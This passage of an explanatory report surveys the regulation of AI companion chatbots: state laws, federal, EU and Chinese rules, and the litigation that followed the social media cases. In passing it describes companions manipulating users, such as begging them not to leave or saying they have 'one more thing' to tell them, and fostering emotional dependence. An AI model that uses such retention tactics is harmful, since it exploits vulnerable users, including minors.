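OpenAI also retired GPT-4o, which was a different kind of safeguard, though the company did not present it mainly as one. Many of the coordinated lawsuits concern this model. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

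Even that small share could mean several hundred thousand people. Some of them organised petitions and described the change as losing a friend or partner, much as Replika users had in 2023. Withdrawing a model can therefore distress the people most attached to it, even if it protects future users. To reduce this distress, a company could give people notice, let them keep their conversations, and check on those who seem to be struggling.

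### What twelve US states require

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The table is based on *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, an analysis by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026).

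| Subject | States | Main requirement | Notable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | All 12 | Tell users clearly that they are talking to AI | Some require repeated notices; Washington also requires companies to stop chatbots claiming to be human to anyone |
| Crisis | All 12 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for repeated or severe signs |
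| Minors | All except New York and Rhode Island | Generally, take reasonable measures to block sexual content and give parents controls | Connecticut forbids offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably cause certain harms |
| Engagement | Generally the same 10, for minors only | Prevent manipulative engagement and emotional dependency | Details vary by state |
| Professional claims | Several | Don't present the chatbot as a mental health professional | Colorado adds dietitians, lawyers and other professions |

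Disclosure rules are the easiest to follow and probably protect users the least. California requires companies to remind known minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Most companion users already know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. A reminder may help someone who is losing touch with reality, but it doesn't address dependence.

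**Crisis protocols** depend on detecting a rare event, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose an app has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning. If its software caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (both invented rates), it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about one alert in eight would be right. For half the alerts to be right, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 of the people who show no such signs.

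A false alarm matters little if the alert only displays a helpline number. It matters much more if the company tells a parent or contacts the emergency services, because it could expose something a teenager had good reason to keep private. If someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has suggested a helpline, Oregon's law requires the company to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot should intervene further. This requirement is more relevant to the dispute in the Raine case than a count of referrals.

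To protect minors, companies have to know which users are minors. Most of the laws apply when a company knows or has reason to know a user's age. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate age using commercially reasonable methods, although Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

A law's wording can decide whether a company has any duty to act. In Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, safety advocates criticise Hawaii's bill for requiring "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. A company could suspect that someone using its app without an account is 14 and still have no duty to act. Connecticut's stricter law forbids offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. Since almost any language model can occasionally produce a harmful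 reply, a cautious company might exclude all minors.

**Bans on manipulative engagement** most directly address the business practices described earlier. They generally cover points and rewards, along with behaviour such as discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help. Daily rewards like Character.AI's Charms seem fairly clearly covered. A companion that begs a user not to leave could also fall under the ban on emotional manipulation.

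A chatbot's message that it has "one more thing" to tell a departing user is harder to classify because it resembles ordinary conversation. In the farewell study, that message kept people longest. A regulator could test the product instead of defining forbidden sentences, for example by saying goodbye a few hundred times and counting how often the companion tries to delay the exit.

California lawmakers dropped a proposed ban on unpredictable rewards before passing their law. The engagement rules also generally leave adults unprotected, although many of the people in the delusion cases and some in the coordinated lawsuits were adults.

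Enforcement differs too. California lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Relying on an attorney general can be a weakness. One critic told Transformer that attorneys general often have to ask for money. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules that other states may copy.

### Federal action, the European Union and China

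The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, test for harm and restrict children's use. The Commission acted under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its questions cover the evidence outsiders most lack, including companies' own tests of how their products affect users.

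Members of Congress have proposed several federal laws. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reports that the CHATBOT Act, from the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz, would instead make companies offer "family accounts" through which parents control their children's use. This would keep companions available to teenagers but rely on parents having the time and knowledge to supervise them, so it would do little for children whose parents don't know they have an account.

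The European Union regulates companions mainly through broader laws. Its AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also bans AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Unlike most of the US engagement rules, these bans protect adults. But a regulator has to show both distorted behaviour and significant harm, and both have been hard to measure in companion trials.

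Europe's revised product liability directive may have more practical effect. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law firm alert, cites it as part of a wider move towards treating AI harms as product defects. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. European claimants will therefore not have to argue that a chatbot is a product, but they will still have to show that it was defective and caused the harm.

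European regulators have also used privacy law. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had no effective way to keep children out.

China published draft rules on humanlike AI in December 2025 that dealt with dependence more directly than any of the American laws. Under the draft, companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, have a person take over when someone threatens suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. The draft would also forbid them to make replacing human contact a design goal. Having a person take over could help far more than giving a helpline number, but it would require a large trained staff and allow strangers to read intimate conversations.

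### How far the social media cases carry over

In February 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a Kentucky school district's claims against social media companies, which resemble those of more than 1,000 other districts (Bloomberg Law, *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools*, 2026). In March, juries in New Mexico and California found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Law, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026).

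Most of the later disputes ended in settlements. YouTube confidentially settled a case in June, a month before its scheduled trial in Los Angeles (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). In August, Meta ended a trial by agreeing to change Facebook and Instagram and to pay the states. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* puts the payment at up to $17.1 billion, while Levy puts the total at $18 billion.

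A second Los Angeles trial never got past jury selection. Meta settled on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled with two plaintiffs the following Monday (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

These results put pressure on AI companies but don't bind them, because a settlement sets no precedent and a jury's verdict applies only to the parties in the case. People suing AI companion companies can benefit most from borrowing the argument about product design. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, so the social media plaintiffs focused on how the products worked, including features they called addictive.

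Plaintiffs suing companion companies have a stronger position on Section 230 because the company's own model writes the replies. Character.AI could argue that its users wrote the characters, but they wrote only short descriptions, and the model wrote the thousands of messages sent to a teenager. eDiscovery Today notes that plaintiffs suing AI companies have already begun to focus on design.

Whether chatbots are products remains in dispute. The Garcia ruling favoured the families, but OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which product liability law would not apply. In another chatbot case in May 2026, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suitable for product liability claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This argument has some merit, since two users never receive quite the same conversation. However, a company chooses the training,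 the memory and the rules for handling a crisis, and those choices affect every user.

Free speech protections may be a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs suing companion companies than for those suing social media companies. A court can order a company to remove endless scrolling without restricting what anyone says. A companion expresses warmth and agreeableness through words, so a rule against them is closer to a rule about speech. Bans on points, notifications and other features outside the conversation are easier to defend.

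A companion also leaves a transcript of every message and reply, which could make a strong case much stronger or a weak one easier to dismiss. By contrast, it is difficult to show that any of the thousands of posts in a teenager's social media feed contributed to an illness.

*Governing AI Companionship* (Wu, 2026) compares the regulation of AI companions and personalised social products more generally. Wu (a different Wu from the one who tested companions' memory) expects litigation and antitrust measures to help against addictive design, but considers the effect of legislation uncertain. Litigation seems more promising than antitrust for companions, because they have little of the network effect that makes a dominant social network hard to leave.

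Demanuele and Arai argue in *AI companions* that governments responded to social media only after its harms had spread, but still have time to act earlier on companions. They suggest that Canada let psychotherapy regulators oversee chatbots marketed as therapy. That would cover products that make medical claims, but not the far more common case of someone confiding in a general assistant.

### Objections to the new rules

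Restrictions may take help away from people who need it. A teenager who can't talk to their parents may find it easier to type a question to a chatbot than to ring a helpline. If a company excludes all minors to avoid lawsuits, some will move to less careful products that don't check for signs of crisis. Adults can also lose support when a chatbot answers any mention of sadness with a phone number. Trials haven't shown a lasting benefit from companions for the average user, which weakens this objection to restrictions, but they also haven't tested the isolated people to whom it most applies.

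Treating minors differently creates privacy risks because a company must estimate every user's age. Estimates based on behaviour require it to analyse conversations, and mistakes lead some adults to hand over a selfie or identity document. Identity checks are especially sensitive on a companion app because they can connect a person's legal identity to their sexual role-play or thoughts of suicide. In 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company it used for customer service. Checking age on the device and keeping only the result, "over 18" or "under 18", would reduce the risk.

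Axios notes that First Amendment challenges have defeated many state laws on children's online safety. Age checks are vulnerable to such challenges because they can burden adults reading or writing lawful material. Disclosure rules and crisis referrals are more likely to survive because they interfere less with what people can say.

Some critics object that state chatbot laws leave out the products most people use. Every state law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots that serve business or other narrow purposes. Most cover only chatbots that seem humanlike and maintain a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and apply to any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

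A law that defines companions narrowly could miss most companion use, which seems to take place on general-purpose assistants. The coordinated lawsuits also concern ChatGPT rather than a dedicated companion app. Whether a particular law covers ChatGPT may depend on whether a court thinks its memory and friendly manner amount to a sustained relationship.

Companies have tried to influence these definitions. In a September 2026 NPR investigation, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported that Google was helping to draft state laws while pushing for loopholes. McQue wrote that technology companies were trying to word the rules to exempt some of their key products. Legislators often need technical advice, so a company's involvement doesn't make a law bad, but it is a reason to check who falls outside the definitions.

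Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* calls for a federal law that would require chatbots to carry disclaimers that they aren't sentient, ban gamified rewards for minors, and make chatbots pause and direct users to help if asked about self-harm. These rules would cost Google little, since it doesn't depend on selling companionship. They also leave out liability, which is central to the *People-First Chatbot Bill* from EPIC, a US privacy group. EPIC wants lawmakers to treat all chatbots as products and hold their makers responsible for harm, as they would the maker of a faulty airbag.

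The law could close the gap more directly by giving a general assistant the same duties as a dedicated companion whenever someone used it for emotional support, whatever the company called it. But the company would have to monitor conversations to know when the duties applied. OpenAI already does this to estimate how many users are in crisis, so the added intrusion may be small for the largest companies.
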